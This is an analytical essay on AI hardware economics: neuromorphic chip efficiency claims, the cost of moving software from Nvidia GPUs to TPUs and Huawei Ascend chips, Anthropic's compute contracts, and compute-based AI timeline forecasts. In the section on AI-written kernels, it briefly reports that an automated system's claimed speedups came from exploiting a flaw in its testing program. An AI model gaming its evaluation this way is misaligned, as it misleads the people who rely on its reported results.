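| TrueNorth (IBM, 2014) | 1 million neurons | Detecting people and vehicles in video | A CPU simulating the same spiking network | 176,000 times less energy per spike event |
| Loihi (Intel, 2018) | About 130,000 neurons | Describing an image with as few features as possible | A standard method on a CPU | Energy × time over 1,000 times lower |
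| Loihi 2 (Intel, 2021) | Up to about 1 million neurons | Removing noise from speech | A small Nvidia GPU | 149 times less energy |
| Hala Point (Intel, 2024) | 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, 1.15 billion neurons | An artificial network fed with random noise | Typical GPU and CPU efficiency | Over 15 trillion operations per second per watt |
| SpiNNaker 2 (Dresden and Manchester) | 152 processor cores per chip | A small language model | Conventional hardware, one input at a time | Matched an older type of network (LSTM) with less energy |
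| NorthPole (IBM, 2023) | 256 cores, 224 megabytes of memory | Recognizing objects in photographs | A GPU made with a similar process | 25 times as many images per joule |

TrueNorth needed only 63 milliwatts to analyse 30 frames of video per second, which is impressive engineering. But the factor of 176,000 comes from a comparison with a CPU simulating a spiking network. Nobody would find cars in a video that way, so the factor is little help in judging TrueNorth against the alternatives.

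A better baseline can shrink the gain a great deal. In 2018 the company Applied Brain Research tested the first Loihi on recognizing a spoken keyword. Loihi used 109 times less energy than a desktop GPU, but only about 5 times less than Intel's Movidius, a small conventional chip designed for neural networks. The speech result for Loihi 2 also depends on the baseline. The GPU ran a 32-bit network, while Loihi 2 ran a pruned, low-precision one, and when the GPU processed ten steps of sound together, Loihi 2's advantage fell from 149 times to about 3. There is still a case for the larger figure, because waiting for ten 8-millisecond steps delays the sound by about 80 milliseconds, and Pierro and colleagues give 40 milliseconds as the accepted limit for this task.

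Intel said that Hala Point's efficiency "rivals and exceeds" that of GPU and CPU systems on conventional neural networks. It reported 15 trillion operations per second per watt, compared with about 2.8 trillion 8-bit operations for an H100, but its total included operations that the chips skipped. Intel had removed 90% of the test network's connections, and only about 10% of its neurons were active at a time, so the chips carried out roughly one in a hundred of the operations counted. Skipping the rest is a real saving if a useful network still works after so much pruning, but Intel's test can't show whether it does because the network's input was noise.

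NorthPole has the most convincing result, on a standard task against a real competitor, but it doesn't use spikes. It does ordinary low-precision matrix arithmetic with all its memory on the chip, much like the SRAM designs from Groq and Cerebras. Dharmendra Modha led both TrueNorth and NorthPole at IBM, so the team with perhaps the most experience of large spiking chips kept memory beside computation but dropped the spikes.

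Intel's researchers had reached a similar view in a 2021 survey of results from the company's Loihi chip. Mike Davies and colleagues wrote that ordinary feedforward networks gained little or nothing from the chip, and that the large gains came from networks with feedback and precise timing, on tasks such as optimization. Neuroscience News' *Neuromorphic Chip Decodes Brain’s Emotion Waves* (2026) reports large gains on one small task of this kind, with a design that classifies emotions from electrical brain signals in 18 microseconds and uses 97.5% less energy than standard models.

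### Language models with and without spikes

*Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the most relevant test so far. The language model tested has 370 million parameters, and its weights are all −1, 0 or 1 times a scaling factor, so it needs additions instead of matrix multiplications. It also replaces the transformer's growing cache with a fixed-size memory, which suits a chip that stores each neuron's state locally. The researchers put each of the model's 24 blocks on a separate Loihi 2 chip.

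| | Loihi 2, 370 million parameters | Jetson GPU, 400 million | Jetson GPU, 500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second when writing | 41.5 | 15.2 | 15.4 |
| Energy per token when writing (millijoules) | 405 | 719 | 785 |
| Energy per token when reading a prompt (millijoules) | 3.7 | 6.8 | 4.4 |

The Jetson is a small Nvidia computer for robots and similar devices. The table gives its best result in each row. Loihi 2 generated text almost three times faster and used a little over half the energy.

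However, the original version of the Loihi model averaged only 39.6% on six language tests, while the 500-million-parameter model on the Jetson averaged 51.1%. The Jetson models also used 16-bit numbers. Generating text for one user mostly involves reading the model's weights from memory, so 4-bit versions could plausibly have erased Loihi 2's lead. The Loihi figures also leave out the layers that convert words to numbers and back, which would need about seven more chips.

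Abreu and colleagues also ran the same model on an H100, which used about 10,000 millijoules per token. This seems a weak baseline. At two bytes per parameter, the H100's memory is fast enough to read the model about 4,500 times per second, but the GPU produced only 13 tokens per second. No program gets close to that limit with such a small model, but a gap of more than 300 times means the GPU was mostly idle, waiting for its software. When the H100 read a long prompt instead, it used 0.9 millijoules per token, a quarter of what Loihi 2 used.

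Their results also show a problem with scaling up. Abreu and colleagues had estimated 59 millijoules per token from measurements on a single chip, but the 24-chip system used almost seven times as much. A model writes one token at a time, and each token passes through the blocks in order, so at any moment one chip is working while the other 23 draw power while idle. Abreu and colleagues expect to reduce this waste, but a larger model would leave more chips idle.

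In 2024 IBM ran a language model with 3 billion parameters on 16 NorthPole cards. The system produced 28,356 tokens per second while drawing 672 watts, or about 24 millijoules per token. The model was eight times as large as the one on Loihi 2, and the system served many users at once, which Loihi 2 did not. IBM calculated that NorthPole was 73 times more energy-efficient than GPUs, but it compared them at the GPUs' fastest response time, a setting that leaves most of their capacity unused.

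Most work on spiking language models happens on GPUs. SpikeGPT, from 2023, had 216 million parameters. In 2025 a group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences released SpikingBrain in versions with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters, both trained on GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX. SpikingBrain processed the start of a very long text more than 100 times faster than a standard transformer, but the speedup came from a form of attention that needs less computation and works just as well without spikes. About 69% of the values in its spiking scheme were zero, so about 31% were active, slightly above the break-even rate that Yan and colleagues calculated for a single time step.

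The energy savings reported for such models are usually calculated rather than measured. *Energy-Efficient and Dequantization-Free Q-LLMs* (2025) estimates that a spiking method could save up to 78.5% on a model with 2.7 billion parameters. Its formula counts the energy used to read weights from memory on the chip. At 4 bits per weight, the model needs 1.35 gigabytes, six times what NorthPole holds, so a real system would need several chips or slower external memory, and both use more energy.

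### The comparison with the brain

People keep working on neuromorphic chips mainly because the brain runs on 20 watts. A rough calculation suggests that its advantage over a GPU comes from both doing fewer operations and using less energy for each. The brain has about 100 trillion connections (some estimates are several times higher), and its neurons fire on average around once per second. That makes 100 trillion events per second, at 0.2 picojoules each. An H100 at full speed does five times as many multiply-and-add operations per second, and each uses 1.4 picojoules, only about seven times as much as one of the brain's events.

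The brain is much further ahead in memory. Storing 100 trillion weights at one byte each would fill 1,250 H100s, which would draw up to 875 kilowatts, more than 40,000 times as much as the brain. The comparison is crude, since a synapse does more than store a byte and an H100 can read its whole memory about 40 times per second. But it suggests the brain is efficient mainly because it keeps an enormous number of connections and uses each one rarely.

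Moving data takes a lot of energy in the brain too. The neuroscientists William Levy and Victoria Calvert estimated that computation in the human cortex takes less than 0.2 watts and that communication takes about 35 times as much. Brains make up for this with dense three-dimensional wiring, which chip factories can't yet match.

Brains need only a little extra food to maintain connections that are mostly idle, but a chip that copied this design would also be expensive, because its owner would have to buy the idle silicon. At $70 per megawatt-hour, the electricity for one of Jensen Huang's $50 billion to $60 billion one-gigawatt data centres would cost about $3 billion over five years. Halving the power would save $1.5 billion, which wouldn't justify buying twice as much silicon. Efficient chips make more financial sense where the grid can't supply more power, because the owner could then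 run more computing on the same grid connection.

### Merit

Spiking networks are also harder to train. Back-propagation depends on how much a neuron's output changes when its potential changes slightly. For a spiking neuron, that change is zero except at the threshold, where the output jumps. Researchers get around this by treating the jump as a smooth slope during training. This works, but the approximation's errors can build up over many time steps. The training program also has to store what happened at every step, so a network run for four time steps needs up to four times as much memory for its activity. Researchers can instead train an ordinary network and convert it to a spiking one, but the converted network usually needs more time steps to reach the same accuracy.

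Memory is the other serious limit. In the Loihi 2 experiment each chip held about 15 million parameters. At that density a model with a trillion parameters would need about 65,000 chips, or 56 Hala Points. Large language models also use most of the weights they read. When they do skip work, they skip whole blocks, such as the unused experts in DeepSeek-V3. GPUs can exploit this kind of sparsity, so they already get some of the savings that neuromorphic designers hoped for.

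### Support

The argument that neuromorphic chips lose for lack of support starts with software. Intel released Lava, an open-source programming framework, alongside its Loihi 2 chip in 2021. Davies said the field needed "software convergence, benchmarking, and cross-platform collaboration", according to I-Connect007. In other words, neuromorphic researchers still lacked common tools fifteen years after CUDA. *Neuromorphic Computing at Scale*, a 2025 review in *Nature* by Dhireesha Kudithipudi and 22 colleagues, also calls for open frameworks and for programming languages that newcomers can learn. Kudithipudi compared the field's position to that of deep learning at the time of AlexNet.

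Neuromorphic chips also have few users. Intel lends its chips to researchers rather than selling them, so Loihi 2 is made in far smaller volumes than a special design needs to pay for itself. Companies that do sell neuromorphic chips aim at small devices. In *Heterogeneous Computing in Space*, Tapson (2026) of BrainChip promotes the company's Akida chip for spacecraft. Spacecraft are a sensible market because they have little power to spare and a slow connection to Earth, but the market is small.

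Public funding for neuromorphic chips has been modest. DARPA gave IBM about $53 million for the programme that produced TrueNorth, far less than Nvidia spent on research in a single year then. Thousands of engineers have spent a decade tuning matrix multiplication, and nobody knows what spiking networks could do with the same effort.

This argument is reasonable for algorithms that researchers haven't invented yet, but weaker for existing chips and algorithms. Better software for ordinary chips has repeatedly reduced the neuromorphic advantage, and neglect can't explain why IBM got better results after giving up spikes. The evidence so far suggests that neuromorphic chips lose on merit in large data centres. They have real advantages in sensors, hearing aids and robots, where a chip waits for occasional signals and has to respond at once, and a lack of software and customers may well be holding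 them back there.

Investors have recently become more interested in unusual chips, especially analog ones. An analog chip can store a weight as a component's conductance, which is how easily it conducts electricity. Applying a voltage produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and currents that meet in a wire add up, so the circuit computes a weighted sum without moving the weights. The difficulties are noise, small differences between components, and the energy needed to convert the results to digital form.

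In December 2025 Unconventional AI, a start-up led by Naveen Rao that aims to approach the brain's efficiency, raised $475 million. Mythic, an analog chip company that had run out of cash in 2022, raised $125 million the same month, and EnCharge AI had raised more than $100 million that February. The three rounds together come to about as much as Graphcore ever raised. Most of the money is for new ways to do the arithmetic of ordinary neural networks, so success wouldn't vindicate chips that compute with spikes.

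Intel has kept its neuromorphic programme through several rounds of cuts. In May 2026 it appointed Pushkar Ranade as chief technology officer, and his job includes developing neuromorphic computing, according to Intel. In *Intel, behind in AI chips, bets on quantum and neuromorphic processors* (2026), the analyst Ian Cutress calls Intel's neuromorphic work the best in the business, but expects technology from this kind of research to work alongside today's chips instead of replacing them. *Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, wants to spend the next 10 to 15 years on a new architecture that may be neuromorphic. Intel will need to be patient while it waits for a product, as Nvidia once could be because it had income from gamers.

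### A test that would settle it

A fair test would set the same task and accuracy for both chips and let each run whichever model suits it best. Requiring both to run the same transformer would favour the GPU. The Loihi 2 experiment favoured the neuromorphic chip by comparing a weak spiking model with a stronger ordinary one. The ordinary model should also run at low precision with well-tuned software.

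The testers should measure energy at the power socket and include the host computer, the cooling, the links between chips and any idle chips. They should repeat the measurement with one user, ten users and thousands, because the result will probably change. They should also divide the price of the equipment by the number of tokens it produces over its life, since a system that halves the electricity bill can still cost more per token.

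The test ultimately has to use models as capable as the ones people now pay for, and no neuromorphic system has yet run one. But Intel could do a smaller version with hardware it already has. At the density of the Loihi 2 experiment, Hala Point could hold a model with about 18 billion parameters, large enough to compare with useful open models on a GPU server. If Hala Point beat the server with one user but lost with a hundred, neuromorphic chips would belong in personal devices and robots. If it lost even with one user, in a comparison that used equally good models and good software, the case for spiking language models would depend entirely on algorithms that don't exist yet.

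## Can buyers leave the dominant chip?

A Google TPU can run the same neural networks as an Nvidia GPU, while a spiking chip needs new algorithms. Switching from GPUs to TPUs is about the easiest change of chip a developer could make. If lock-in is strong, few buyers will have made even this switch, although Google has rented out TPUs since 2018.

### What happens to a program on another chip

In theory, switching chips takes almost no work. AI developers write in frameworks such as PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, and the makers of all three say their frameworks work on both GPUs and TPUs. Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The Grand Illusion*. They took about 65 functions from each framework, including most of the 20 used most often, and ran the framework's own tests for them on an Nvidia T4 GPU and a third-generation TPU.

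| Framework | Passed all tests on the GPU | Passed all tests on the TPU | Passed only some tests on the TPU | Did not run on the TPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 78% | 71% | 15% | 14% |
| PyTorch | 92% | 57% | 27% | 17% |
| JAX | 98% | 97% | 0% | 3% |

Of the PyTorch functions that ran on both the GPU and the TPU, 81.4% were more than ten times slower on the TPU. The most popular functions failed about as often as obscure ones.

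The more functions a program uses, the more likely it is that at least one will fail. If each function works with probability *p*, independently of the others, a program with ten different functions runs unchanged with probability *p*<sup>10</sup>. For PyTorch on the TPU, this is 0.4% if only fully working functions count and about 16% if partly working ones count too. For JAX it is 74%.

These figures probably exaggerate how hard it was to move a large neural network. A PyTorch sorting function took about 6,000 times as long on the TPU, but a convolution, which is mostly matrix multiplication, took only 1.5 times as long. A TPU program also has to be compiled before it runs, which may explain much of the delay in such short tests. A training run can compile its program once and then repeat it for weeks.

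Google designed JAX with TPUs in mind, and 92% of the JAX functions ran faster on the TPU, but hardly any failed on the GPU. So in 2023, a team could move between the two chips fairly easily if it had started in JAX, but not if it had started in PyTorch. A team might have chosen PyTorch without thinking about how this would limit its choice of hardware.

Google has since tried to fix this. In October 2025, Google and the developers of vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, released a version that runs PyTorch models on TPUs through JAX. They reported about 20% more throughput than the earlier method. That December, Reuters reported that Google was working with Meta, where PyTorch began, on a project called TorchTPU to let PyTorch users move to TPUs with few changes.

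A program can also run correctly on a new chip and still waste much of its speed. PyTorch programs usually need little rewriting for AMD's GPUs, and AMD's MI300X is rated a third faster than Nvidia's H100. But when the research firm SemiAnalysis multiplied large matrices on both chips in December 2024, the MI300X was slower because of its software. It reached about 620 trillion operations per second, or 47% of its rating, while the H100 reached about 720 trillion, or 73% of its rating.

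### Why large buyers find it easier

Rewriting and tuning a program costs roughly the same whether its owner then rents ten chips or a million. If the move costs *F* and saves a fraction *s* of the owner's spending on computing, *C*, it pays when

$$sC > F.$$

Suppose twenty engineers need a year to move a program, at $500,000 each, and the new chips do the same work for 20% less. The move costs $10 million, so the developer recovers that cost only if it would otherwise spend at least $50 million running the program on the old chips. A university group that would otherwise spend $200,000 would save $40,000, about enough to pay one of the engineers for a month.

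At the other extreme, Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A 20% saving would recover a $10 million switching cost in about half a day. Anthropic's switching costs were certainly much higher, but they would have to be in the billions to outweigh such a saving for long.

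### AI systems that write chip code

Nvidia's engineers spent years writing fast kernels for its GPUs. If AI systems can write kernels for other chips, *F* falls and smaller developers can afford to move.

AI models were poor at writing kernels at first. In KernelBench, a test Stanford researchers published in February 2025, models had to replace PyTorch code with faster kernels in 250 tasks, from single operations to whole networks. Without further help, the best models beat PyTorch in fewer than 20% of the tasks. In the same month, the Japanese start-up Sakana AI announced an automated system that it said made kernels 10 to 100 times faster, but other programmers found that the system had exploited a flaw in the testing program.

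By February 2026, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University had trained a system called CUDA Agent that did far better on the same test. Its kernels beat PyTorch's optimizing compiler on all the tasks with single operations or short sequences of operations, and on 92% of the tasks with larger networks.

But CUDA Agent writes code for Nvidia's chips, so it doesn't help anyone leave. AI models learn from existing programs, and far more of these are written in CUDA than in the languages of other accelerators. MultiKernelBench, a 2025 benchmark, gave AI models similar tasks for Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Huawei's AI chips, and the models did worse on the platforms that appeared less in their training data. AI could therefore have strengthened Nvidia's lead at first.

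KernelEvolve, a system Meta described in December 2025, gets around the lack of examples by looking up information about each chip as it works. It produced correct kernels for the same 160 PyTorch operations on Nvidia's GPUs, AMD's GPUs and Meta's own accelerator. Meta said the system cut the work from weeks to hours.

Writing kernels is a good task for AI systems because a computer can check the results against those of the original program and time both. But speeding up a kernel may help the whole program only a little. In 2025 Google's AlphaEvolve made an important kernel for training Gemini 23% faster on average, which cut total training time by 1%. Moving a large training run also involves dividing the model among thousands of chips and finding faults that appear only after days of running, which are harder to test automatically. Still, rewriting and tuning kernels used to be one of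 the biggest costs of moving, and it is clearly getting cheaper.

### Nvidia's share of the world's AI chips

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips made up about 65% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and Google's TPUs about 18%. Epoch measures capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the rated 8-bit speed of an H100.

These shares are hard to compare with earlier ones. Epoch's ownership data begin in the first quarter of 2022, when Google had already been using TPUs for about seven years. If the counts for some chipmakers start later than Nvidia's, Nvidia's early share will look too high and its decline too steep.

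The shares are also cumulative, so they change more slowly than purchases do. Suppose the world's capacity triples in a year, from 100 units to 300, while one company's share falls from 75% to 65%. Its total rises from 75 units to 195, so it supplied 120 of the 200 new units, or 60%. Revenue shares make Nvidia look stronger than it is, because they leave out the TPUs Google uses itself.

Google itself owned nearly all of the chips behind its 18% share. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world's total. It estimates that TPUs supplied almost 4 million of these, with a plausible range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Even Google got about a fifth of its capacity from other companies' chips, which it needs partly because its cloud customers ask for them. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle each got most of their capacity from Nvidia. Epoch left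 out the chips Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, but these are far fewer than Google's or Amazon's.

At the end of 2025, only one of the five largest American owners of AI chips relied mainly on chips other than Nvidia's, and it had started building its own before Nvidia had a chip with matrix units.

### Anthropic

Anthropic is a more useful test because it rents most of its chips and could have stayed with Nvidia alone. Anthropic (2026) says that it trains and runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and that this lets it match each job to the chip that suits it best. In October 2025 it announced a plan to use up to a million TPUs, and in April 2026 it signed up for several more gigawatts of TPU capacity starting in 2027.

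This took a lot of work. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic has its own software for spreading work across these chips and AMD's, and that the company calls this software the product of "years of significant investment".

Running several kinds of chip also causes continuing trouble, because engineers have more places to look when something goes wrong. In August and September 2025 some users noticed that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic later traced this to three faults, two of them on TPUs. A wrong setting on the TPU servers occasionally made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A bug in the TPU compiler sometimes made the program drop the most probable next word, but only with certain batch sizes and settings, so it was hard to reproduce.

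Anthropic's contracts show how much it is prepared to spend on alternatives. It disclosed them in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, and in later amendments. The table combines Sean's account of the first amendment with contract terms from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

| Supplier | Commitment ($ billion) | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
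|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least 121.3 | 2026–2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least 110.0 | 2026–2036 | If Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least 44.9 | 2026–2033 | If Microsoft seriously breaches the contract, or for capacity it hasn't delivered |
| SpaceX (Nvidia GPUs) | Up to 120.5 | 2026–2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
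| Google and others (more TPUs) | An estimated 125–150 | Delivery 2028–2031 | Payments depend on delivery and other conditions |

We can't tell from the cloud contracts exactly how much Anthropic will spend on each kind of chip, because Google and Amazon also rent out Nvidia's GPUs. But the further $125 billion to $150 billion is for TPUs. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes another arrangement, in which lenders provide roughly $35 billion to buy TPU systems that use more than a gigawatt of power, and Anthropic leases them. Jensen Huang's estimates for an Nvidia data centre imply $33 billion to $45 billion of equipment per gigawatt. On these rough figures, TPUs are at most moderately cheaper per gigawatt, though the price per unit of useful work could differ much more.

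Anthropic hasn't left Nvidia, either. According to Zinner, its Nvidia capacity from SpaceX will cost about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once SpaceX has delivered all of it. Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft total about $34 billion a year when spread evenly over their terms. Anthropic may spend more than those minimums, but in 2027 it could still pay more for Nvidia chips than it is obliged to pay all three clouds together.

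Anthropic can give up the SpaceX chips at short notice, but it owes Amazon money until 2036 whether or not it uses the capacity. Although Anthropic's own software makes it easier to move work from one chip to another, moving work off Amazon's chips would not end those payments. A better chip in 2030 would have to compete with capacity that Anthropic has already committed to pay for.

Long contracts are also cheaper. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on short-term computing capacity, which the company said cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. By 10 November, Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, had reached $900.9 billion, according to *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes,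 2026).

### OpenAI, Oracle and a shortage of chips

OpenAI trained its best-known models on Nvidia's GPUs but may now buy Google's TPUs. The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips* cites one unnamed person for the plan. The terms are unknown, and both companies declined to comment in October 2026, so the deal remains unconfirmed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plans to Buy Google’s Chips as Part of Its AI Build-Out* (2026) presents the plan as part of an effort to add computing power quickly, which suggests that OpenAI may want more chips as much as it wants an alternative to Nvidia's.

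OpenAI isn't cutting back on Nvidia. According to *OpenAI，计划采购谷歌TPU* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, Huang said in August that OpenAI's existing and planned Nvidia systems came to about 12 gigawatts and could grow to 16 by 2030. OpenAI's inference chip with Broadcom, Jalapeño, will be in addition to these systems.

Developers who don't want to deal with Google directly will soon have another way to rent a TPU. On 27 October 2026 Oracle (2026) announced that it would offer them on its cloud, the first large cloud company besides Google to do so. The service starts in 2027, and Oracle hasn't disclosed prices, capacity or TPU models, according to EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Bring Its TPU Chips to Oracle Cloud in 2027* (2026). Oracle also plans to install Cerebras's chips and Jalapeño, according to CBINEWS's *Oracle云引入谷歌TPU，并打通ChatGPT集成* (2026). A small laboratory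 might find it easier to use a TPU through a cloud it already rents from, but it would still have to adapt its programs.

Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was more than double that of a year earlier. Its sales can grow even as buyers shift towards other suppliers, because buyers are expanding so fast. If a developer that used only Nvidia chips triples its capacity and gets half of the new total from other suppliers, it still has 1.5 times as much Nvidia capacity as before.

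The shortage makes it hard to infer what buyers prefer. When every good chip sells, a developer may take TPUs because it can't get enough GPUs, or GPUs because Google has no TPUs left. Large TPU purchases prove that buyers can use TPUs, but not that they would choose them if they could get enough GPUs. For the same reason, Nvidia's record revenue is weak evidence that its customers can't leave.

### Forced switching in China

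Chinese developers had much less choice. In October 2022 the US government barred exports of the best AI chips to China. Nvidia designed slower versions that stayed within the rules, including the H800 that DeepSeek used. A year later the government tightened the rules to cover those too.

Nvidia's next version for China, the H20, had only 15% of the H100's speed at 16-bit arithmetic, but its memory was faster, at 4 terabytes per second. It could reach its rated speed with about 37 operations per byte read from memory, compared with about 300 for the H100, so it was poor value for training but quite good at generating text. In April 2025 the US government began to require licences for the H20 too, which stopped sales. It allowed sales again that summer, but by then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

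Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company, supplied much of the replacement with its Ascend chips. Epoch AI estimates that by early 2026 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed.

Chinese companies quickly got inference working on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei's cloud was serving DeepSeek's R1 model within weeks of its release in January 2025. DeepSeek's researchers reportedly found that an Ascend 910C reached about 60% of an H100's inference performance. DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, and V4, released in April 2026, both had code for Ascend on the day they came out. When V4 was released, DeepSeek said it expected to cut the price of the larger V4 model once Huawei's next systems shipped in volume.

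Training was much harder. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train R1's successor on Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek never completed a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Ascend for inference. Training requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly for weeks, and a fault in one can stop all the others. A fault during inference usually spoils only a few answers, because the chips work in small, separate groups.

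Other developers have trained models on Huawei's Ascend chips. In 2025 Huawei trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a language model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 of them, which reached 30% of their theoretical maximum speed. Meta had reported 38 to 43% for Llama 3.1 405B on H100s, though that model is simpler to divide among chips. In January 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-Image, an image generator that it said it had trained entirely on Ascend. But Huawei could rely on its own chip designers, as Google's researchers can, and an image generator needs far less computation than the largest language models.

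Some Chinese buyers kept using Nvidia chips by buying smuggled ones. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that smugglers brought more than 100,000 A100s and H100s into China in 2024. Others rented Nvidia chips in data centres abroad.

That suggests strong lock-in, though Nvidia's chips may simply have been better. US rules stop TSMC from making Huawei's best designs and limit Huawei's supply of stacked memory. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix system, with 384 Ascend chips, did about 1.7 times as much arithmetic as Nvidia's rack of 72 GPUs but used about four times the power. Under these conditions, a developer may prefer Nvidia without having any problem with Huawei's software.

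The chip shortage has probably hurt China more than the cost of switching has. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies, and that their share had been falling. The estimate excludes smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad, but Epoch doubts that smuggling could close much of the gap.

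### Was lock-in weak, or can only the largest buyers escape?

On one reading of this evidence, lock-in was never very strong. Buyers stayed with Nvidia while it had the best product anyone could buy, and started using TPUs and Trainium in large numbers soon after Google and Amazon could offer enough good ones. Anthropic grew from a small start-up into one of the world's biggest TPU users in about five years. Even Chinese developers, with worse chips and immature software, had large models running on Ascend fairly quickly.

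On the other reading, only very rich companies can leave the dominant chip. Google, Amazon and Meta design their own chips, and Anthropic can pay for years of work on software. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up, had about 20 employees when it chose TPUs for its research in 2025, but it had raised billions of dollars. A group with a modest grant would have far less money to move its old PyTorch programs to another chip.

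The second reading describes developers better, as we would expect if switching is mainly a fixed cost. In Arthur's model, too, a buyer with a strong enough preference follows it regardless of what others buy. But most small companies that use AI never write chip code. They pay for answers from a model such as Claude, and Anthropic decides whether a TPU or a GPU produces them, so these companies switched chips without noticing. Lock-in therefore matters most to people who train or modify their own models on a limited budget, including most academic researchers.

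Both readings also concern a fairly small move, because TPUs, Trainium, Ascend, AMD's GPUs, Jalapeño and Cerebras's wafers all multiply matrices and can run a transformer. Their success is good evidence that Nvidia can't keep the largest buyers to itself, but little evidence about whether those buyers would adopt a chip that needed a different kind of model.

Better data could settle whether buyers can leave Nvidia. Researchers could repeat the 2023 portability study on current software, testing whole models instead of single functions, and record how many hours it takes to move each model with and without AI help. They would also need the cost per token of the same model on each chip, after equal effort on tuning. Anthropic and Google probably have such figures but have good commercial reasons to keep them secret.

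Purchases would be better evidence of lock-in once chips are no longer scarce. Lock-in was weak if small and medium-sized developers then moved to cheaper chips or Nvidia had to cut its prices to keep them, and strong if they kept paying substantially more for Nvidia chips that did the same work. Evidence could come sooner from China. In April 2026 Epoch AI reported that Nvidia was preparing to export the H200, a much better chip than the H20, to Chinese customers. If the US and Chinese governments allow free sales, developers who have already rewritten their programs for Ascend will have to decide whether to rewrite them again for Nvidia.

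## How much does the choice of hardware change AI timelines?

A developer who pays too much for chips, or can't move to better ones, gets less computation for the same money. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some level of ability, and many timelines depend on when developers can afford enough computation to train such a system. Worse chips should therefore delay AI, and we can estimate by how much using forecasters' methods.

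### The equation behind the forecasts

Forecasters usually treat the computation in a training run as a product of three factors:

$$\text{training computation} = \text{spending on chips} \times \text{price-performance} \times \text{running time}.$$

Price-performance is the number of operations per second that a dollar's worth of chips provides. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on H100s at $30,000 each, the price Epoch AI uses for 2023. That buys about 33,000 chips, with a combined rating of 3.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> 16-bit operations per second. If the chips run for 100 days at 40% of that speed, roughly the share Meta achieved in training Llama 3.1 405B, they do about 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts recent frontier training runs at around 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

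Training computation is the product of several factors, so their growth rates multiply. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. Those costs already include the effect of longer runs, so the remaining factor of about 1.4 comes from cheaper computation. An older Epoch AI breakdown gives yearly growth of 1.41-fold for the speed of each chip, 1.69-fold for the number of chips and 1.53-fold for running time. Faster chips supplied only about a quarter of the combined growth in that breakdown, measured on a logarithmic scale.

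The length of training runs can't grow for much longer. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and that developers will reach this limit around 2027.

### Cotra's forecast from 2020

Ajeya Cotra used this approach in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) to estimate when somebody could afford to train an AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used the human brain to estimate how much computation the training would take. Her estimates ranged from about 10<sup>28</sup> operations, based on the computation one person's brain does while growing up, to about 10<sup>41</sup>, based on the computation done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history.

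She then projected how much computation developers could afford. According to a summary by Epoch AI, she assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years and level off after a millionfold fall, which would take about 50 years at that rate. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years. Her median date was about 2050. The model did not include the possibility of a new kind of chip, such as one that computes with light.

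Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, compares these assumptions with later data. Cotra's estimates of spending and price-performance were close, but she expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year and they improved by about 200%. She had relied mainly on one study of how much computation it took to match AlexNet, and progress on that old, easy task was slower than at the frontier. Overall, she expected "effective" computation, which counts better algorithms as extra computation, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

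Tom Davidson published an updated version of her model in 2023, with a median date of 2043. When John Crox used Epoch AI's growth rates in that version, the median moved to 2030. The estimate for algorithms accounted for most of the 13-year change, and chips accounted for very little.

### Price-performance since the 1990s

Forecasters have measured different trends depending on the period and the chips they counted. The two oldest figures in the table come from AI Impacts, a research group that studied the price of computing in 2017.

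| What was measured | Doubling time (years) | Time to improve tenfold (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing in general, the 25 years to 2017 (AI Impacts) | 1.2 | 4 |
| Cheapest hardware, 2011–2017 (AI Impacts) | 3–5 | 10–16 |
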